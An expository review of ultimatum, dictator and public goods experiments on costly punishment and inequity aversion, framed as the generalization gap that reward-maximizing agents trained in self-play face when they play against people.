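# Human fairness norms and costly punishment as a generalization gap for reward-maximizing agents

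## The games, the selfish prediction and what the gap means

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to lower someone else's. For example, a person might reject a small share of a sum of money even though both sides then get nothing, or pay to fine a group member who did not contribute. Economists have studied this behaviour for more than forty years, mostly with a few short games played for real money.

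The same behaviour matters to computer scientists who build agents, programs that choose actions. Many agents learn to play games by trying to earn as much as possible, and often their only training partners are other agents that do the same. Those partners have little reason to give up earnings to punish others. An agent trained only with them may do well in training and badly with people. Machine-learning researchers call this drop in performance between training and new conditions a generalization gap.

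### Three games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, say 100. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who rejects an offer of 30 therefore pays 30 to take 70 away from the proposer. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) describes the first experiment on the game, run in the late 1970s, in which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze had economics students in Cologne divide sums of 4 to 10 German marks.

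The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the right to reject. A dictator who gives away 30 out of 100 always keeps the other 70. Fear of rejection cannot explain a gift in this game, so researchers often run the two games side by side.

The public goods game with punishment is played by a group in two stages. In a group of four, for example, each player might start with 20 units of money. In the first stage, each decides how much to put into a shared pot, and every unit in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four, including those who contributed nothing. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 and each player ends the stage with 32. If nobody contributes, each ends with 20. If three contribute everything and one keeps his 20, the free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24. In the second stage, the players see what everyone contributed and may spend money to reduce someone's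 earnings. If each unit spent removes 4 from its target and the three contributors spend 2 each on the free-rider, he loses 24 and falls to 20, while they fall to 22.

The general form comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. Player i starts with y, pays in gᵢ and earns

xᵢ = y − gᵢ + a·(sum of all contributions) − (punishment received) − c·(punishment dealt out).

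For a group of n, the return a is between 1/n and 1, so each contribution costs the contributor money but makes the group richer. The price c of removing one unit from someone else is between 0 and 1. The group size of four and the return of 0.4 match an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, while the 20 and the price of 0.25 were chosen here for easy arithmetic.

### What purely selfish players would do

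If every player cares only about their own money and knows that the others do too, backward induction solves all three games. This means working out what the player with the last move would do, then taking that choice as given when working out the move before it.

The responder moves last in the ultimatum game. She accepts any offer of 1 or more, because she would get zero by refusing. The proposer foresees this and offers 1, keeping 99. An offer of 0 leaves the responder indifferent, and if she accepts it, the proposer keeps everything. Osborne shows that when money is perfectly divisible, the only equilibrium offer is zero, because the proposer could always keep more by halving a positive offer.

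The dictator game has one move, and a selfish dictator keeps the whole sum. In the public goods game the last move is punishment, which costs money and brings none back, so selfish players never punish. They know this in the first stage, so the threat of punishment gives them no reason to contribute. Each unit a player contributes returns only 0.4 to that player, so nobody contributes. All four players end with 20 each, when they would have had 32 each if everyone had contributed everything.

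People depart from these predictions. Most ultimatum offers are between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and people often reject offers below 20 percent, according to the summary of experiments in *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *Taking games* cites a 2011 count by Engel in which 64 percent of dictators give something.

### Equal splits held up by a threat

The selfish split is only one of the ultimatum game's equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose the responder accepts any offer of 50 or more and rejects anything lower, and the proposer offers 50. The proposer would get nothing if he offered 49, and he would keep less if he offered more than 50. The responder gets 50 and would get nothing by refusing it. Neither gains by changing, so the equal split is also an equilibrium,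 even when both players are entirely selfish.

The same reasoning works for any other number. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) set up a version with a sum of 40, in which the proposer picks an offer from 1 to 40 and the responder picks the smallest offer she will take. Every pair of matching numbers is an equilibrium, so there are 40 of them. Backward induction leaves only the one in which both numbers are 1.

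It discards the others because the responder's threat is not credible. Lecture notes from UC San Diego illustrate this with an offer of 49. A responder who has vowed to refuse anything but 50 would be foolish to refuse 49 once it was offered, so the proposer should not believe the vow. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame-perfect if every player's plan would still be the best one from any point the game might reach, which rules out such threats.

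This objection is strong if players think ahead, but much weaker if they learn their strategies by trial and error. Gale and colleagues hold that most behaviour, in the laboratory and outside it, is learned that way. A responder with a habit of rejecting low offers loses nothing as long as nobody makes them, so experience gives the responder little reason to drop the habit. Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006), in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, go further and call backward induction a discredited account of how people play. They think people bring a social norm into the laboratory, and the norm determines which of the many equilibria they play, which leaves little for learning to change.

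A learning agent that maximizes its own payoff may settle on a selfish split or an equal one, depending on its partners and its history, so an equal split does not prove that anyone values equality. Actual rejections are harder to explain by payoff maximization, because in each of these equilibria no one carries out the threat to reject.

### A dislike of inequality

One explanation of real rejections is that money is not all that people care about. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a simple formula for this. With two players, who earn xᵢ and xⱼ, the satisfaction or utility of player i is

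Uᵢ = xᵢ − α·max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β·max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

Only one of the two subtracted terms can be above zero at a time. When the other player earns more, i loses α for each unit of the difference, and when i earns more, i loses β for each unit. So α measures aversion to disadvantageous inequality, and β measures aversion to advantageous inequality. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, and that β lies between 0 and 1. They find a β of 1 implausible because a person with that value would be willing to throw money away just to shrink a lead.

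The smallest offer that a responder accepts follows in a few lines. Write s for her share of the sum, with s below one half. The proposer gets 1 − s, so she is behind by 1 − 2s, and accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to her. Rejecting gives both players zero, which is worth zero. She accepts if

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/2, or 25 percent. An offer of 20 out of 100 leaves her 60 behind the proposer and is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 to her, so she rejects it. An offer of 30 is worth 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, so she accepts it. The threshold rises to one third at α = 1 and four ninths at α = 4. It never reaches one half, so no responder of this kind rejects an equal split.

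A dictator who gives away a share s, where s is no more than half, is ahead by 1 − 2s. His utility is (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s), which equals (1 − β) + s(2β − 1), so whether giving more makes him better off depends only on the sign of 2β − 1. He gives exactly half if β is above 0.5, gives nothing if it is below 0.5, and is indifferent if it equals 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt concede that this prediction is wrong, because many dictators give something between nothing and half. To allow for intermediate gifts, they let the discomfort of being ahead grow faster than the lead, which complicates the formula.

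Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 and 0.331, respectively. A responder with the average α would reject less than about 24 percent of the sum, and a dictator with the average β would give nothing. Individuals vary considerably around these averages. In their review, Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference and a minority are purely self-interested.

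The formula can also explain punishment in the public goods game, since a contributor who is behind a free-rider can narrow the difference by fining him. In the four-player example, where a fine costs the punisher 0.25 per unit removed, Fehr and Schmidt's condition for a credible threat is that a player who punishes alone has an α above 3. If three players share the punishing and each has a β of 0.6, an α above 0.6 is enough. So a few people who mind being behind can make contributing worthwhile for a selfish player.

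Two features of the model matter for its use in machines. First, it describes choices without specifying the motives behind them. Fehr and Schmidt note that a positive α may represent a dislike of unequal outcomes or a wish to punish bad intentions, which people often infer from unequal outcomes. Second, a dislike of inequality does not by itself produce rejections. Osborne points out that a proposer who knew exactly which offers the responder would refuse would never make them. Rejections occur when responders differ and the proposer, unable to tell which kind he faces, has to predict what the responder will accept.

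### How an agent learns to play

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Here, a reward-maximizing agent means one whose reward is its own payoff and doesn't include anyone else's.

Zheng and colleagues study agents that each keep a table estimating how much every possible offer will bring in, given what happened in the previous round. After each round, the agent moves the estimate for the offer it just made part of the way towards the payoff it received plus a discounted estimate of what the next round will bring. It nearly always makes the offer with the highest estimate, but about once in a hundred rounds it tries one at random. It has a second table for the role of responder. Neither table contains anything about fairness. The estimates for low offers fall if responders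 reject them and stay high if responders never do.

What such an agent learns therefore depends on its partners. The easiest partners to obtain are copies of the agent itself. In self-play, these copies play each other and all learn from the results, so no human players or records of human play are needed. This method produced the programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go. Those are two-player zero-sum games, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) explains that in such games an equilibrium strategy secures at least the value of the game against any opponent, even one who plays unexpectedly.

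The guarantee does not hold when both players can lose at once, as they do when a responder rejects an offer. For example, if a proposer from the equilibrium in which the offer and the minimum accepted are both 10 meets a responder from the one in which both are 50, the responder rejects the offer and both earn zero. Yet each is playing an equilibrium strategy and did well with its old partner. Outside the zero-sum case, self-play can also cycle without reaching an equilibrium, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

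More computing power does not solve the problem. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses language as an example. Agents that learned from scratch to send each other messages would almost certainly not arrive at English. A complex cooperative game may allow many conventions, of which people use only a few, and agents cannot learn which ones through self-play. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues), which presents Cicero, an agent that negotiates in the board game Diplomacy, describes the likely result as a strategy incompatible with human norms and expectations.

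Self-play can still help without a guarantee, however. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), language models scored 2.5 to 6 times as high with people after self-play training as before it.

The alternative to playing well with copies of oneself is to play a best response, the strategy that earns most against a particular partner or population. Finding it requires a partner model, a prediction of how the partner will act. For example, Fehr and Schmidt fit the results of ultimatum experiments by assuming that 30 percent of responders have an α of 0, 30 percent 0.5, 30 percent 1, and 10 percent 4. Suppose a selfish proposer knows these proportions and has 100 to divide. If he offers next to nothing, 30 percent of responders will accept and he will earn about 30 on average. If he offers 25, 60 percent will accept and he will earn 45. If he offers a third, 90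 percent will accept and he will earn 60. Everyone will accept 44.4, but he will earn only 55.6, so his best response is to offer a third. An observer who saw only that offer might think him moderately fair, but he would give nothing in the dictator game.

### Measuring the failure

An agent's generalization gap is how much its payoff falls when people replace the partners it trained with. Its regret against people is how much less it earns with them than the best response to them would earn. An invented example shows the difference. The sum is 100, and people accept each of six possible offers with the chances shown.

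| Offer | Chance that people accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 40 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 52.5 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 57 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 50 |

The best offer is 40, which earns 57. An agent whose training partners accepted every offer learns to offer 1. Its expected payoff is 99, but with people it earns 9.9. The gap is 99 − 9.9 = 89.1 and the regret is 57 − 9.9 = 47.1. The gap is larger by 42 because it includes the drop from 99 to 57, which even a perfect proposer could not avoid with these people.

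Either the gap or the regret can be zero while the other is not. An agent that learned among partners who insist on half offers 50, expects 50 and gets 50, so it has no gap, but its regret is 7 per game. An agent that learned to offer 40 to partners who always accepted expects 60 and earns 57, so it has a gap of 3 and no regret.

In the public goods game, four selfish agents that train together contribute nothing and earn 20 each. If one of them then plays with three people who contribute everything and fine free-riders as in the example above, it again earns 20. Comparing the two scores would show no problem. But if those people don't fine full contributors, the agent could have earned 32 by contributing everything, so its regret is at least 12.

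The gap is easier to measure than regret, which requires an estimate of how people would have responded to moves the agent never made. The gap requires only two scores, and papers on agents that must cooperate with strangers routinely report scores of this kind. For example, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests agents with partners from their own training run, agents produced by other methods, programs that imitate recorded human play, and people.

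The word "regret" also has a looser meaning in this literature. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) uses it for the loss from a suboptimal decision, ignoring coordination. In that paper, the plain score worked better than this kind of regret for choosing practice layouts.

### Two questions

One question is whether reward-maximizing agents base their offers and contributions on wrong forecasts of what people will accept and punish. The other is whether giving these agents a dislike of inequality would fix the problem.

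The formula shows that the fix does not work for every β. A proposer that assumes its offer will be accepted chooses as a dictator would, so β changes its offer only above 0.5. With the average human β of 0.331, offering 1 is worth about 66.6 to the agent and offering 50 is worth 50, so it still offers 1 and its regret against people stays at 47.1. With a β of 0.6, it would offer 50 and cut its regret to 7, even though it would have learned nothing about people.

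A dislike of being behind affects an agent's offers indirectly, through its training partners. If copies of an agent with an α of 0.75 train together, the responders reject anything below 30, so the proposers can learn to offer 30, which earns 52.5 on average with the people in the table. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapted the formula for agents that collect rewards over many steps. But an agent with no dislike of inequality and an accurate estimate of the acceptance rates would offer 40 and have no regret.

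## Laboratory experiments on rejection and costly punishment

### Offers and rejections

The worked example above used invented acceptance rates. Real ones go back to the Cologne experiment, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) described in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Seven of the 21 proposers offered half, and the average offer was 37 percent of the money, according to lecture slides by Falk, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. A week later, with experienced players, only two proposers offered half, the average offer fell to 32 percent, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

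Later experiments produced similar averages. In *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4 percent, and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. In *Social preferences across different populations*, Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues (2021) analyzed only offers, using 96 results that met strict design criteria. The average offer was 41.5 percent, and averages in individual experiments ranged from 25 to 56.8 percent.

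The rejection rate of 16 percent applies to the offers proposers chose to make, which were mostly fairly generous, so it is a poor estimate of how often people reject an offer of 10 percent. Some experimenters avoid this problem with the strategy method, in which each responder states the smallest offer she will accept before she sees one, so that her answer covers every possible offer. But Oosterbeek and colleagues found rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher with this method. An agent that learned acceptance rates from such answers might overestimate how often people reject offers in live play, and offer too much.

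The players in the pooled results were also a narrow group. Of the 75 results, 28 came from the United States, and 64 percent came mainly from economics or business students. People in some other societies play quite differently.

### Raising the stakes

The median sum in those experiments was 10 dollars. A responder who refuses 2 dollars gives up little, so fairness might matter less when the sums are larger.

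Proposers hardly change their offers when the sum being divided changes. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 studies that varied the sum and found a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations in ultimatum offers. Responders reacted more in an experiment by Slonim and Roth in Slovakia, which Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016) review in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*. Each person played ten rounds against changing partners, and raising the sum 25-fold cut the rejection rate by about half.

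There was little evidence about very low offers at high stakes, because proposers rarely made them. To elicit such offers, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, recruited 916 villagers in Northeast India and had each pair divide 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees, the last worth about 410 dollars or 1,600 hours of local wages. The instructions told proposers that a responder who wanted as much money as possible would accept any positive amount, so they should offer the minimum. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), who reprint this wording in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, give the average offer as 19 percent. That is less than half the usual figure, but because of the prompting it doesn't show what proposers would offer on their own.

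The table sets the two experiments side by side. The Indian figures are for players who had not earned money in an earlier task.

| Experiment | Sum to divide | Hours of local wages | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 60 crowns | 2.5 | 17.1% |
| Slovakia | 300 crowns | 12.5 | 12.1% |
| Slovakia | 1,500 crowns | 62.5 | 8.8% |
| India | 20 rupees | 1.6 | 46.4% |
| India | 200 rupees | 16 | 36.0% |
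| India | 2,000 rupees | 160 | 19.6% |
| India | 20,000 rupees | 1,600 | 0% |

Rejections in India fell even though offers became smaller shares of the total. The last row shows no rejections, but a summary of the paper, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), counts one among the 24 offers at the top stake. With so few offers, the true rate could be as high as one in five. Rejection still seems rare when a year's income is at stake, although the same summary reports that people rejected more than a quarter of offers at 2,000 rupees, about a month's income.

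In ordinary experiments, the share matters far more to responders than the amount. Oosterbeek and colleagues calculate that raising the sum by 48 percent reduces rejections only as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point. A responder would therefore be about as likely to accept 31 out of 100 as 44.4 out of 148 (a 30 percent share), even though the second offer gives her 13.4 more.

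Fehr and Schmidt's formula fits this insensitivity but not the Indian results. The smallest acceptable share, α/(1 + 2α), doesn't depend on the sum, so the formula implies the same rejection rates at 20 rupees and at 20,000. Karagözoğlu and Urhan suggest letting α and β change with the stakes. A forecaster who learned acceptance rates from 10-dollar games could probably use them for 100-dollar games, but would predict too many rejections in games for a year's pay.

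### Paying to fine free-riders

A responder who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game gives up money to reduce the proposer's payoff, and the proposer's offer determines the cost. Rejecting 20 out of 100 costs the responder 0.25 for each unit the proposer loses, and rejecting 40 costs 0.67. In the public goods game, the experimenter sets the cost of punishment, and a player can punish one group member without reducing the others' payoffs.

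Fehr and Gächter ran the best-known experiments of this kind. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), they used the same group size and returns as in the four-player example above, and participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings from the first stage. The first point cost the punisher one token, but later points cost more, and ten points cost 30 in total. Some groups stayed together throughout, while others changed members every round.

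Without punishment, contributions fell over the rounds, coming close to zero in the changing groups. With punishment, they held steady or rose. In fixed groups, more than four-fifths of people contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment, while about half contributed nothing in the last round without it.

A player in a fixed group may punish a free-rider as an investment, because the punisher benefits if the free-rider contributes next time. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter removed that motive by ensuring that no two of their 240 students met more than once. Punishers paid one unit to fine someone three. Still, 84 percent of the students punished at least once, and they kept punishing in the final round, when there were no later rounds to influence. In about three-quarters of cases, an above-average contributor fined a below-average one. In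 the last round with punishment, roughly three-quarters of the students contributed 15 or more of their 20 units, whereas without punishment a similar proportion contributed 5 or less.

Selfishness alone cannot explain why participants paid to fine strangers in the last round. But they may have brought habits from daily life, where they meet the same people again, and six rounds may have been too few to unlearn them.

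Many laboratories have since repeated the design. Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, compared contributions with and without punishment in 83 studies from 18 countries, with 7,361 participants. In Fehr and Gächter's first experiment, the effect was 1.65 standard deviations for fixed groups and 1.35 for changing ones. It was 1.35 in their second experiment and about 0.3 in two Swiss samples that played only once. In a single round, fines can affect contributions only through fear of being fined, so most of the effect in longer games probably comes from people adjusting after they are fined or see others fined. An agent that learns during play would learn the same lesson, but it would have to pay fines to do so.

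The effect also depends on how much a fine costs the punisher and how much it takes from the target. Egas and Riedl varied both in an internet experiment in the Netherlands, reported in *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Maintenance of Cooperation* (2008). Contributions held up only when a fine cost the punisher little and the target a lot. Balliet and Van Lange's figures for the four versions of this experiment range from −0.09 to 0.50. A threat that works at one price may therefore fail at another, and an agent that has learned to expect punishment should not expect it at every price.

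### What punishers earn

Fines destroy money on both sides, so higher contributions do not necessarily make a group richer. Egas and Riedl found that earnings were lowest in the one version where punishment sustained cooperation. But punishment can raise earnings in longer games. Gächter, Renner and Sefton, in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in Britain. In the 50-round games, groups with punishment earned more than groups without it, because once everyone contributed they seldom needed to fine anyone. Balliet and Van Lange put the effect on contributions at 0.71 for the short games and 1.95 for the long ones.

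In all these experiments, people who were fined could not retaliate. *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added a stage in which people saw who had fined them and could pay to fine those people in return. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

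In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In some versions, a player could also punish the other by paying 1 unit to make them lose 4. This option increased cooperation but left average earnings unchanged, and the people who used it most earned the least. Bad luck may explain part of this link, since an uncooperative partner both lowers a player's earnings and provokes punishment. But the highest earners also responded to such partners differently, by no longer cooperating instead of paying to punish.

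A reward-maximizing agent may therefore not be making a mistake when it learns not to punish. The concern is that it might assume everyone else is equally unwilling to punish.

### Why people reject and punish

Fehr and Schmidt attribute rejections to a dislike of unequal outcomes. A second explanation is that people respond to intentions and punish those who treated them badly when they could have treated them better. A third is spite, a wish to reduce other people's earnings regardless of what those people have done.

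Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested the importance of intentions in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003). In their mini-ultimatum games, the proposer divided ten units by choosing between two offers. One offer always gave eight units to the proposer and two to the responder. The other varied from game to game, and responders knew what it was.

| The proposer's other option (proposer/responder) | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
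|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

Accepting gives the responder two and the proposer eight in every row, and rejecting gives both zero. If responders cared only about outcomes, they would reject at the same rate in all four games. They actually rejected five times as often when the proposer had passed up an equal split as when the only alternative was worse for the responder. Spite directed at everyone can't explain this difference either, because the opportunity to harm the proposer is the same in every game.

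Intentions do not explain all rejections either. When proposers had to choose between two identical 8/2 splits, they had no way to be kind or unkind, yet 18 percent of responders rejected the offer. Some of them may have disliked the unequal split itself.

Experimenters can also separate the motives for punishment by changing the price of a fine. If a fine costs the punisher as much as it costs the target, the gap between them stays the same. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player facing one opponent would never buy such a fine, because it costs money without reducing inequality. *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (2005) found that cooperators still paid to fine people who had not cooperated, which looks like retaliation. Some non-cooperators had also been fining cooperators, but they stopped when fines no longer changed the gap, so their spite seems to have been a desire to get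 ahead.

Rejections in the impunity game fit none of the three explanations well. In this game, a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share while the proposer keeps his, so rejection increases inequality and harms only the responder. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues, in *The Private Rejection of Unfair Offers and Emotional Commitment* (2009), found that 30 to 40 percent of responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection, which rules out sending a message as the motive. Perhaps these responders did not want to think of themselves as people who put up with unfair treatment.

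The evidence favours a mixture of motives, with intentions explaining much of the rejection in the mini-ultimatum games and much of the punishment by cooperators. An agent that models people by their payoffs alone would expect the same reaction to an 8/2 offer in all four games, and would be badly wrong about at least some of them. To predict these reactions, it would need to represent the offers it could have made as well as the one it did make.

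### Putting numbers on inequity aversion

To apply their formula to whole groups of people, Fehr and Schmidt had to assume how α and β vary. The values of α given earlier come with matching values of β:

| Share of people | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 |

If proposers know these proportions, the selfish 30 percent offer a third, as calculated earlier. Those with a β of 0.25 offer 44.4 percent, which everyone accepts and which gives them slightly more utility than offering a third. The remaining 40 percent offer half. The average offer is 43.3 percent, not far from the 40.4 percent that Oosterbeek and colleagues found. The model is much less accurate on rejections. Only the 10 percent of responders with an α of 4 reject anything, and they reject only the selfish proposers' offers, so the predicted rejection rate is 3 percent.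 The real rate is 16.2 percent. Either actual proposers misjudge what responders will accept, or responders are tougher or less consistent than the table implies.

Binmore and Shaked criticized this distribution in *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* (2010). They argued that the ultimatum data do not determine it, that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen values that suited the other games they wanted to explain, and that they used different values in later work. Fehr and Schmidt rejected the charge of selective fitting in *On Inequity Aversion*, published the same year. They said they had picked a deliberately simple distribution to show that one mixture of selfish and fair-minded people could produce equal splits in some games and very unequal ones in others. They also pointed to later experiments that supported the model.

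The critics have a point, because ultimatum offers cannot distinguish a β of 0.55 from one of 0.6. A proposer offers half at any β above 0.5. But the difference can determine whether a player contributes in the public goods game. Suppose everyone contributes everything and one player considers holding back a unit. She would gain 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and get one unit ahead of each of the others. With several players the formula averages these leads, so being ahead would lower her utility by β. Without the threat of a fine, she keeps contributing only if β is at least 0.6, the value Fehr and Schmidt assigned to their fair-minded 40 percent. At 0.55, she would hold back unless someone threatened to punish her.

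Other researchers have since measured the parameters directly. Fehr and Schmidt's table implies an average α of 0.85, while Nunnari and Pozzi found 0.467. For β, the averages are 0.315 and 0.331. The table is therefore about right on average for β but overstates how much people mind being behind. It also assumes that people with a high α have a high β, but Blanco, Engelmann and Normann estimated both for the same individuals in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2011) and found no significant correlation. The formula predicted average behaviour across several games fairly well but often failed to predict what a given person would do.

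That may satisfy an engineer who wants a rough model of a population, but it is less useful to an agent that bargains with one person at a time and has to guess which kind of person it faces.

### Costly punishment outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments are anonymous, and the experimenter decides what they can do to one another. They usually can't complain to a free-rider, warn others about him or leave the group. Often they can only contribute less themselves or pay to punish him.

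The philosopher Guala built on this point in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012). He accepted that the experiments measure real dispositions but doubted that costly punishment by individuals explains how people cooperate in ordinary life. He reviewed the anthropology of small societies and found plenty of gossip, ridicule and shunning, which require little sacrifice, and joint action in which many people share the burden. He found few cases of individuals making a serious sacrifice to punish a free-rider on their own.

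Several replies appeared alongside his article. One was that effective threats are seldom carried out, so punishment may be rare because it works. The long British games illustrate this. But costly punishment would also be rare if it hardly mattered, so counting cases cannot settle the question. Critics also objected that gossip and shunning are costly, since a person who spreads blame may make an enemy and one who avoids a neighbour loses the neighbour's help.

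Field experiments provide more direct evidence. For *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012), Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had actors break everyday rules in the Athens metro, such as the rule against littering. Most bystanders did nothing, but a minority confronted the offender, a stranger they were unlikely to see again. In *Direct and Indirect Punishment Among Strangers in the Field* (2014), Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach also gave bystanders a chance to withhold help from the offender. Many withheld it, and fewer confronted the offender directly.

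People sometimes make sacrifices to punish strangers outside the laboratory, but they do so less when a less demanding response is available. Rejection rates and fines from anonymous games are therefore most useful for predicting behaviour in similarly structured settings, such as a one-off online negotiation where people can only accept or reject an offer. In a market or workplace where people can complain or take their business elsewhere, an agent that treats them unfairly may lose their cooperation without ever being fined.

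## Experiments across societies and antisocial punishment

Most of the evidence on costly punishment comes from students in Western Europe and the United States. In some other places, people pay to fine both free-riders and group members who contributed at least as much as they did. Economists call fining these contributors antisocial punishment. An agent that has learned from either Western students or selfish partners will not expect it.

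### Small-scale societies

Between 2001 and 2010, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues published studies in which members of small-scale societies played the ultimatum game and similar games for real stakes. The societies ranged from whale hunters, who depend on working together, to people who mostly hunt and gather on their own. Play varied widely. Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010) report in *Culture and cooperation* that a few characteristics explain much of this variation: how far people's livelihoods depend on cooperation, how much of their food they buy, how large their communities are and whether they belong to a world religion. Balliet and Van Lange report that market trade and world religions were also associated with more use of punishment to sustain cooperation.

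These are correlations among a small number of societies (15 in the project Henrich's team reported in 2005), so they cannot show whether trade makes people fairer or fair-minded people trade more. An anecdote from Kenya suggests how daily life might affect play. The instructions for a public goods game described it in neutral terms, but the players named it "harambee", their word for community work. They seem to have recognized a familiar situation and followed its rules.

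In some bargaining experiments, responders also refuse offers of more than half. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, suggest that people may be suspicious of someone who seems too generous. Neither a selfish responder nor an inequity-averse one, under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, would refuse such an offer. If an inequity-averse responder's share s is above one half, she is ahead by 2s − 1, and accepting is worth s − β(2s − 1). With s = 0.6 and β = 0.6, that is 0.48. The value stays above zero for every β below 1, while refusing is worth zero. An agent that raises its offer to make acceptance more likely could therefore lose the deal with some people, which neither model predicts.

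### One game in 16 cities

Large modern societies all rely on markets and on cooperation among strangers, so they differ much less in these respects than small-scale societies do. But their members still play economic games differently. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston to Chengdu. They chose students of similar age and class in every city, so that differences in play would not just reflect education or income.

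The group size, the 20 tokens per player and the return of 0.4 were the same as in the earlier four-player example. Groups stayed together throughout and usually played ten rounds without punishment, then ten with it. In the punishment rounds, players could assign each other up to ten points, and each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. Players never learned who had punished them.

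The table gives average contributions, out of 20, for half of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When punishment was possible, students in Boston contributed the most of all 16 cities and students in Athens the least. Without punishment, the differences between cities were smaller and the order was quite different. Students in Muscat contributed more than those in Boston, and students in Melbourne contributed the least. Someone who had watched only the rounds without punishment could not have predicted which groups would contribute the most once punishment was possible.

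Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, though the evidence for some of them is weak. It made no significant difference in the other five. In previous experiments of this type in the United States and Western Europe, punishment had always raised contributions.

Players in all the cities fined free-riders about equally hard, but cities differed in how players treated people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Players in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham hardly ever fined such people, while those in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh often did. In some cities, players fined them as harshly as they fined free-riders. The more a city's students spent on this antisocial punishment, the less they contributed, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities. Differences between cities do not fully account for this link. When Herrmann and colleagues compared groups within the same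 city, each additional point of average antisocial punishment still went with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower.

### Who gets fined

Whether punishment counts as antisocial depends on how much the punisher contributed relative to the person punished. A player who contributes 2 tokens and fines someone who contributed 3 has punished antisocially, although most people would call both free-riders. Herrmann and colleagues later put their data online, so others could check how much the results depend on this definition.

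In *Who punishes?*, Andrews (2024) looked at absolute contributions instead. In 14 of the 16 cities, people who contributed more received smaller fines, generally by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens for each extra token they contributed. In Riyadh and Muscat, there was no significant relationship, so a generous player could expect about the same fines as a free-rider. Contributing more did not lead to larger fines in any city. People in Athens and Samara therefore fine free-riders most and also fine many others, but they don't punish generosity as such.

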